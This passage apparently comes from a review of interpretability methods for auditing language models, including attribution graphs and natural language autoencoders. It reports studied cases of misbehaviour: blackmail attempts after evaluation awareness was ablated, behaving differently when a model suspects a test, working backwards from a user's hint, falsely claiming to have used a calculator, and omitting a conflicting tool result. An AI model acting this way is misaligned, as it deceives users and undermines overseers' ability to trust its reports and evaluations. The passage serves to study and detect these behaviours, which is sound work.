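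In another experiment, they injected a concept into the user's message and began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. The model named the right concept in most trials, which is more often than Lederman and Mahowald's "apple" answers would suggest. But because the supplied opening already said that the model had detected a thought, the experiment tested whether the model could name the concept, not whether it could detect the injection.

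After the most active J-space directions were removed, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from a text about as well as before. Its accuracy on the questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of the removal. The removal reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could keep the intermediate results in its written text. The lens is therefore most useful to investigators when a model answers without a chain of thought.

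The lens also picked up considerations that the model left out of its replies. Opus 4.5 once received made-up search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and ignored them without explanation. While the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model ignored the results because it took them for an attack. In this case, however, Gurnee and colleagues don't report testing whether removing those concepts would have changed the reply.

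They did run such a test on Sonnet 4.5, in a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used. The lens showed words such as "fictional", and the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the directions for words related to testing and fakery, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to have been one cause of its good behaviour, but it can't have been the only one, since the model still refused in 167 runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

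### Objections to the J-space results

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), whom Anthropic invited to respond, mostly find the central result convincing but disagree about how much it establishes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The comparison with consciousness matters less here than whether the J-space contains what the model reasons with.

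In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors argue that the J-space is probably only an approximation of any such workspace. A model may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, but the lens has only the word "dog" for both. They also question the evidence that J-space directions influence unusually many parts of the network, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says, so some of that influence is to be expected. The comparison with the remainders of concept directions is open to a similar objection, although this way of choosing directions did not guarantee a gap as large as 59% against 5%.

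Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objects that removing the direction for "test" in the blackmail experiment also makes the model less likely to write the word "test", and that what the model writes affects what it does next. The ablation may therefore have worked partly by changing the chain of thought, rather than by removing an unspoken belief. Nanda still expects that some of the effect did come from removing the belief, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

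Nanda and two colleagues also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. Swapping one language for another worked, and swapping a chosen item had a weak effect in the expected direction. But on questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the result may not reflect step-by-step reasoning. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the researchers made mistakes. The core finding therefore has some support from outside Anthropic, but the strongest evidence that models use these concepts in reasoning still comes from Claude.

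Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them, with many false positives. He puts it in the same class as sparse autoencoders, which he calls "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed", even though he worked on the negative studies from 2025. It is reasonable to use all three reading methods to suggest explanations that investigators then test by other means. In the prompt-injection case, an investigator might never have thought of the explanation without such a method, but could then test it by ablating the relevant directions or changing the search results.

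### Comparing explanations with internal states

Investigators can also start from the model's explanation and look inside the model for the concepts it mentions. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) automated this for four models with public weights, three from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Mistral. Another model, Qwen3-32B, lists the concepts in an explanation, and the researchers check each one against the internal states of the model that gave it.

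Some questions require two steps, such as naming the country of the director of the film *Persona*. If the model's answer is "Sweden" and its explanation names Ingmar Bergman as the director, NeuroFaith searches for Bergman in the activations and counts the explanation as faithful if it finds him in at least one of the relevant states. For correct answers, 48.4% of the smallest Gemma model's explanations passed this test, compared with 68.8% of the largest model's.

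By that standard, "faithful" means only that the concept is present. The model might represent Bergman and still reach "Sweden" through a direct association between the film and the country. The search may also miss a concept that the model used. Across the four models, it found the correct intermediate concept in only 48 to 65% of the cases where the final answer was right. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often took a shortcut, but an imperfect search could produce the same result.

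Their second test, on news articles and legal documents, does measure influence. They find a direction *v* for each concept by subtracting average activations, remove increasing amounts of it, and fit a straight line to the probability of the model's original answer:

- *h*′ = *h* − *s* *v*, with *s* between 0 and 1
- P(answer | do(*h* = *h*′)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> *s*

The slope β<sub>1</sub> measures how much the concept matters, and it counts as zero unless it is statistically significant. The score for an explanation is then:

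faithfulness = cited concepts that influenced the answer / all cited concepts

Average scores for correct answers ranged from 53% to 96%, depending on the model and the dataset. Larger models didn't consistently do better. When models classified articles as world news, their unfaithful explanations often cited business concepts, and vice versa.

The score penalises an explanation for citing something irrelevant, but not for leaving something out. If a model rejected an applicant because of her qualifications and her race, an explanation that mentioned only her qualifications would score 100%. NeuroFaith would therefore miss the type of failure that the planted-hint tests detect, unless investigators added their own concepts to the list.

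Bhan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise unfaithful explanations from the model's activations after it had written them. The probes achieved F1 scores of 61 to 75%, a measure that combines the share of unfaithful explanations a probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The probes learned from NeuroFaith's scores, so they would also have learned its mistakes. It is also unclear whether they found a general sign of unfaithfulness. In the largest Gemma model, the direction for two-step questions was somewhat similar to the one for news articles (0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), but pointed partly the opposite way from the one for legal documents (−0.37).

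Steering the models along the faithfulness direction turned about 9 to 11% of unfaithful explanations of two-step answers into faithful ones. But NeuroFaith classifies these explanations as faithful if it can find the concept they name inside the model. The steered explanations therefore matched what can be read from the activations more closely, but they may still have named a step that the model never used.

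## Can the computation be traced from question to answer?

To find out whether a model used Ingmar Bergman to get from *Persona* to "Sweden", an investigator has to trace the computation from the film's title to the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that attempts this by producing an attribution graph, a diagram of estimated causal links that run through features from a prompt to one token of the answer.

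Patching Clara's résumé tested two components the investigator had already thought of, leadership and wealth. An attribution graph includes whatever features are active, so it can reveal a step that nobody had guessed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a step in how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. The researchers had set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead, but they found features for "rabbit" active before Claude began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

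### Building a graph

Language models have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within each token. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it imitates a step of the computation:

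- *a*<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc,ℓ</sub> *x*<sub>ℓ</sub>)
- *ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = sum over layers *k* ≤ ℓ of *W*<sub>dec,*k*→ℓ</sub> *a*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and *a*<sub>ℓ</sub> lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The prediction *ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> combines features from layer ℓ and all earlier layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from October 2024, had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token.

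The substitute is far from perfect. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with its substitute, and the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50% of test cases. (They left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence.) For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs was 21.7%. To study a particular prompt, the researchers calculate the error *e* at each layer and token and add it back:

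*y*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *e*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Researchers add error terms to correct the substitute model, and they hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

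With these parts fixed, the strength of the link from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is a simple product:

*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> × *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

The activity of *s* is *a*<sub>*s*</sub>, and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the weight of its connection to *t*. A feature's total input is the sum of all the links into it. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 2.0 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error term. An investigator can then explain 3.5 of the 4.0 units of input.

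The other 0.5 cannot be traced further because it comes from error terms, which have no incoming links and no readable content. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace which part of the request had led to the refusal.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. An algorithm prunes it by keeping only the nodes and links that most influence the answer, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

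Researchers then name the remaining features from example texts, as with sparse autoencoders, and group related ones by hand. The names are approximate. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, so a box labelled "say 'during'" would be several narrower features that a person had grouped.

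The last step is to test the graph by intervening in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also had direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to have used both the path through "Texas" and the direct one.

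These interventions are a fairly coarse check. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes confirmation more likely. A broader test removed features and compared the measured effects on other features with the strength of influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the substitute model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

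### Adding 36 and 59

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Haiku's graph for this sum had two main paths that ran in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into one for that combination of digits, which fed into a feature for a sum ending in 5.

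The two paths then combined to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The feature for the combination of 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

To test whether the paths were separate, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs weakened the rough-size path but not the last-digit path. When Haiku answered 98, it seems to have added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, and Haiku answered 91. The interventions are good evidence for two separable paths, but they don't confirm every detail of how the paths work.

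People labelled the features, but arithmetic allowed an unusually strict check on the labels. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 as prompts and recorded when each feature was active. Earlier, when they relied on ordinary text examples, they had made many mistakes, such as labelling the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5.

The corrected label also worked outside arithmetic. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. For this journal, the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

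They then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation was partly right, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit. But the graph showed a rough estimate of the sum instead of a carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a different process. That is plausible, and it resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices with theories from their culture. However, the researchers traced the answer, not the explanation, so the graph is evidence that the explanation was inaccurate but doesn't show how Haiku produced it. The graph also leaves out part of the computation, and the error terms could hide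 something like carrying, although the estimate and the last digit are enough to produce 95 without it.

### Working backwards from a hint

In a harder problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4.

In the graph, Haiku's 0.8 came from the user's answer, though it could be mistaken for a rough calculation because the true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. Features for the "4" in the hint and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing by 5, then to one for 4 / 5 = 0.8, and then to features for writing an 8. Haiku had calculated which cosine would give the user's answer and presented it as a step towards that answer.

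Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. Suppressing "4 / 5 = 0.8" or "say 8" made a response beginning with 8 less likely. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the number in the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. They also varied the hint in an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem contained a real calculation of the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

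Changing the hint alone would have shown that the answer depended on it. The graph and the interventions also show how the hint affected the answer, which matters for judging the chain of thought. A model could use a hint to decide which of two honest calculations to trust, but here the model took from the hint the number it was supposed to calculate.

Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as "motivated reasoning". The graph contained features for numbers and division, but none they could identify as representing a wish to agree with the user. It also couldn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The researchers suspect features related to flattery or to using hints were involved.

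When the user gave no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku was probably guessing. The evidence for this is weaker than in the case with the hint, where interventions confirmed a particular path. The transcoder may have missed something the model did, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

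The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find before they analysed these prompts. An auditor investigating a real incident might not, and would then have more trouble finding the important path among hundreds of nodes.

### Coverage

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

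Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed that Haiku answered B because it had attended to option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. A graph of the choice between Clara and Martin could likewise show that the model wrote "Clara" because it attended to her name, but not why it attended to hers rather than Martin's.

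Another gap is that a graph normally includes only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and the name of a famous person suppresses them. When Haiku invents a fact about someone, an investigator needs to know why those features were inactive. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

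Anthropic wrote in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues warned against relying on the method for safety audits. They wrote that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem.

### Improvements since 2025

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention patterns. Each attention layer has several components called heads, and each head calculates a score for how much one token should draw on another. The score depends on the activations at both tokens, so the researchers could split it into contributions from pairs of features:

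score = sum over pairs (*i*, *j*) of *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub> (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *W*<sub>QK</sub> *v*<sub>*j*</sub>) + bias and error terms

Feature *i* is at the token that receives information, and feature *j* is at the token that supplies it. Their activities are *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *a*<sub>*j*</sub>, their directions are *v*<sub>*i*</sub> and *v*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *W*<sub>QK</sub> contains the head's weights.

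The researchers used this method on the question about the war and found heads that responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They tested this by suppressing the feature on B and adding it to A or C. They still couldn't trace in any detail how Haiku had worked out that 1945 was correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues also used the extension to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found some attention heads that responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others that responded when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed Haiku's answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence of the mechanism one might expect, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow".

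Kamath and colleagues built these graphs with sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, which made it easier to work out what each attention head contributed. But the links through MLPs are no longer simple products and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Their examples don't include the cosine problem, so why Haiku used the hint remains unexplained.

Other researchers have questioned whether a trained substitute is necessary. *Circuit Tracing* had reported that transcoders did much better than the model's own neurons, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through the neurons directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It also distinguishes how closely a substitute reproduces each MLP's output from how well it does when it replaces all of them. A substitute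 can do well on the first test and still do badly on the second, and only the second bears on whether it can explain the model's behaviour. A graph made from the model's own neurons avoids the risk that the substitute works differently from the model, but someone still has to interpret the neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders carry this risk by design. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that treated each layer separately gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but less accurate if the original model builds up the concept in stages. It is also unclear whether several different graphs could pass the same interventions.

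Automation has reduced some of the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically. *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of what activates each group and how the group affects the output, then has Claude Opus 4.6 summarise them. Its tests on Llama 3.1 8B included questions about state capitals and cases of harmful medical advice. Labels written by a model still need the same checks as labels written by a person.

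Outside investigators can now use the method on some models with public weights. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have reimplemented it, and that an open-source library supports small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a Gemma model that takes both images and text, but human experts still work out the final circuit from each graph.

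### Long transcripts

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line, can produce thousands of tokens before it does anything an investigator wants to explain. An attribution graph usually explains one token. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the method worked, a trained reader could understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, explaining every token in a transcript with 5,000 output tokens would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

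Investigators therefore have to choose which tokens to trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) selects tokens from a chain of thought and combines their graphs into one compact graph per sentence. In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic traced "some transcripts of interest", and one of the graphs helped explain why the model had ignored a tool's result (*System Card*, 2026). So tracing can explain a particular step in an agent's work, at least for a developer with full access and a suspicious token to start from.

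Tracing a single step may not be enough, however. If an agent deletes a file because of a plan it wrote 2,000 tokens earlier, the graph for the deletion may lead back only to the words of the plan. The investigator then has to trace why the model wrote those words, and each additional graph adds its own error terms.

Work on public models has not closed this gap. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses circuit tracing to study how Qwen-3 models handle an agent's memory, which is one part of an agent's work. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs to judge whether code written by a small Gemma model is correct, but it skips prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the tracing manageable. Clara's and Martin's résumés would probably exceed that limit.

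*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers a coarser method, AttriCoT, for longer texts. It divides a chain of thought into units, such as sentences, and estimates how much the probability of each unit depends on the earlier ones, usually by leaving out one unit at a time. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than other methods' estimates did. It could help an investigator find the sentence in a long transcript that led to a decision. In the cosine problem, it might connect the 0.8 to the user's hint, but it would not reveal the division by 5, which took place inside the model.

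## Can a second model put the first model's internal states into words?

An attribution graph takes a trained person hours to read, and someone still has to name its features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) instead trains one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary English sentences. An investigator could apply this method to the token where a model chose Clara and read a paragraph about what the activation contains. It is hard to tell whether that paragraph deserves more trust than the model's own explanation, because a language model wrote it too.

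### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation (the target model). The verbalizer describes an activation in four or five short snippets of text. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, in which the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent one token. The reconstructor turns the description back into a list of numbers that should match the original activation, without access to that activation or the text that produced it.

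If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *ĥ* the reconstruction, then:

- *z* ~ verbalizer(*h*)
- *ĥ* = reconstructor(*z*)
- loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²
- variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

In the last line, *h̄* is the average activation, so the measure compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always predicting that average. If those errors were 0.3 and 1.0, the autoencoder would explain 70% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 60% to 80%.

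Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model processes a batch of text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of these activations.
3. The reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

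The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions already explained 30 to 40% of the variance. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point. The verbalizer thus learned how to describe thoughts from guesses by a model that had seen the text but not the activations.

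The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and investigators have to choose which tokens to examine.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Does the model think this applicant is wealthy?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a variety of tasks and found that they matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. Training requires questions with known answers. For example, researchers can instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations and ask the oracle what the model will talk about.

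The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second gives the oracle a motive to agree with. They trained on a single narrow dataset, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording.

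A natural language autoencoder receives no question, which helps when investigators don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such transcript, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

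### The ignored tool result

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, users couldn't see tool outputs and the model was to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

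The model may have trusted its own arithmetic without registering a conflict with the tool's result, or it may have knowingly concealed the conflict. The descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

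They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool. When the model wrote its reply, it attended to both this early answer and the tool's result, but more strongly to the early answer.

The two methods work differently, so their agreement is good evidence about where the 491 came from. But the conclusion about the model's honesty depends on where in the transcript the verbalizer happened to use words about deception, and nothing in the reported graph would confirm it.

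The translation may also have been less necessary than it seems. In their study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in this case to Claude Opus without giving the cause, and did the same for three other cases that Anthropic had published, including the Russian replies. Opus could guess the cause each time. It helped that Opus knew there was something to explain, and a guess still needs evidence, but these cases don't show that translation finds causes nobody would otherwise have considered.

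### Tests of unspoken evaluation awareness

Investigators may also want to know whether a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so they made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether their measurements changed accordingly. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model judge whether the description of each one referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The judge agreed with the researchers on 97% of the 186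 descriptions they checked.

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) |
| Steer the model towards or away from evaluation awareness | The measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations tried |
| Rewrite the prompts to be more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, with several differences small enough to be noise |

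On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

The comparison with coding transcripts is rather weak. The measure flagged two of the 50 transcripts, both understandable mistakes because the conversations were about designing evaluations. But with such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored 6% may not differ from ordinary coding. The rates of 16% and 26% are more convincing, particularly since the measure flagged less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

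In the blackmail test, by contrast, the method detected awareness in fewer transcripts than the model expressed it in. Describing only fifty of several thousand tokens can easily miss a short remark, but the descriptions failed to mention a test even at tokens next to the remark. This was the only one of the 16 evaluations in which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it was the best opportunity to compare the method with the model's own statements. An investigator shouldn't treat a lack of positive results as evidence that a model was unaware.

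Šekrst and Geld object that the three manipulations show only that some internal state differs between evaluations and real use. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. Some of the flagged descriptions, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", do read like remarks about format, and a model could recognise a test's format without believing that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure rises and falls with the model's belief, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

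### A translator that confabulates

The verbalizer often makes false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions against the text that the target model was reading. For Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

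These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about the model's thinking, such as that it wants to mislead a grader. Because claims about thinking are harder to verify, Šekrst and Geld propose using the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for them, but they accept that nothing guarantees the two rates are similar.

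The second model, or verbalizer, may also be an unreliable reporter. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods using invented people with made-up favourite foods, sports and drinks. When only the target model had learned these facts, neither method could read any of them from its activations. When only the verbalizer had learned them, a faithful translation of the target's activations should have contained none of them, but one method still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time because the verbalizer was answering from its own memory.

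Neither of those methods trains the verbalizer on reconstruction, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's method. But a verbalizer that starts as a copy of its target contains nearly all the information the target does. If it used that information to fill a gap, its output could look just like a successful reading of the target's internal state.

### Does reconstruction keep the translator honest?

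If a false description produces a worse reconstruction, training should gradually remove it. This happens with statements that carry no information. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small Qwen model in which every warm-start summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds.

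A false statement can persist if it helps the reconstructor. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write warm-start summaries in which every statement was false. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, nearly as much as the 70% explained by one with a normal warm start. But a judge accepted only 0.7% of its claims, compared with 7.6% for the normal one, which was therefore about ten times as accurate. Both rates are far below Anthropic's, so the small model may exaggerate the problem.

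This seems to be partly because descriptions usually end with a remark about the last token of the text, and even the false summaries nearly always quoted that token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraphs of Claude's normal summaries still explained 67% of the variance.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can establish what a reader will learn from the descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a reader would misunderstand every description that used either word. The penalty for leaving the warm-start style makes such a code less likely. Paraphrasing the descriptions also made Anthropic's reconstructions only slightly worse, which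 is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state and still be wrong about what it does. This can happen even without a code. In Clara's case, a description might say that the text is about university rowing and that the model is counting apparent wealth in her favour. The mention of rowing might be enough to rebuild the activation almost perfectly, so the claim about wealth could be false without much effect on the score, even though it is the part the employer needs.

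Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which claims were true. Deleting false claims did more damage when they were close to the subject than when they were unrelated. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is what one would expect if the score rewarded closeness to the subject rather than truth.

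### Repeated claims and edited descriptions

Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and Anthropic's researchers give them more weight. This is a sensible way to filter out invented details, but it is less effective against systematic errors, because the same verbalizer writes every description and neighbouring activations are similar. The researchers also tested this method only on claims about the text.

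Edits give more direct evidence. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference to the model's activation at that token:

- Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)
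- *h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked cleanly only about half the time. It might also have only made the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids that difficulty. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but without the formula it always gave an odd number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions of one token in the formula and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers much more often than steering in a random direction did, although neither "rewarded" nor "penalised" refers to odd numbers.

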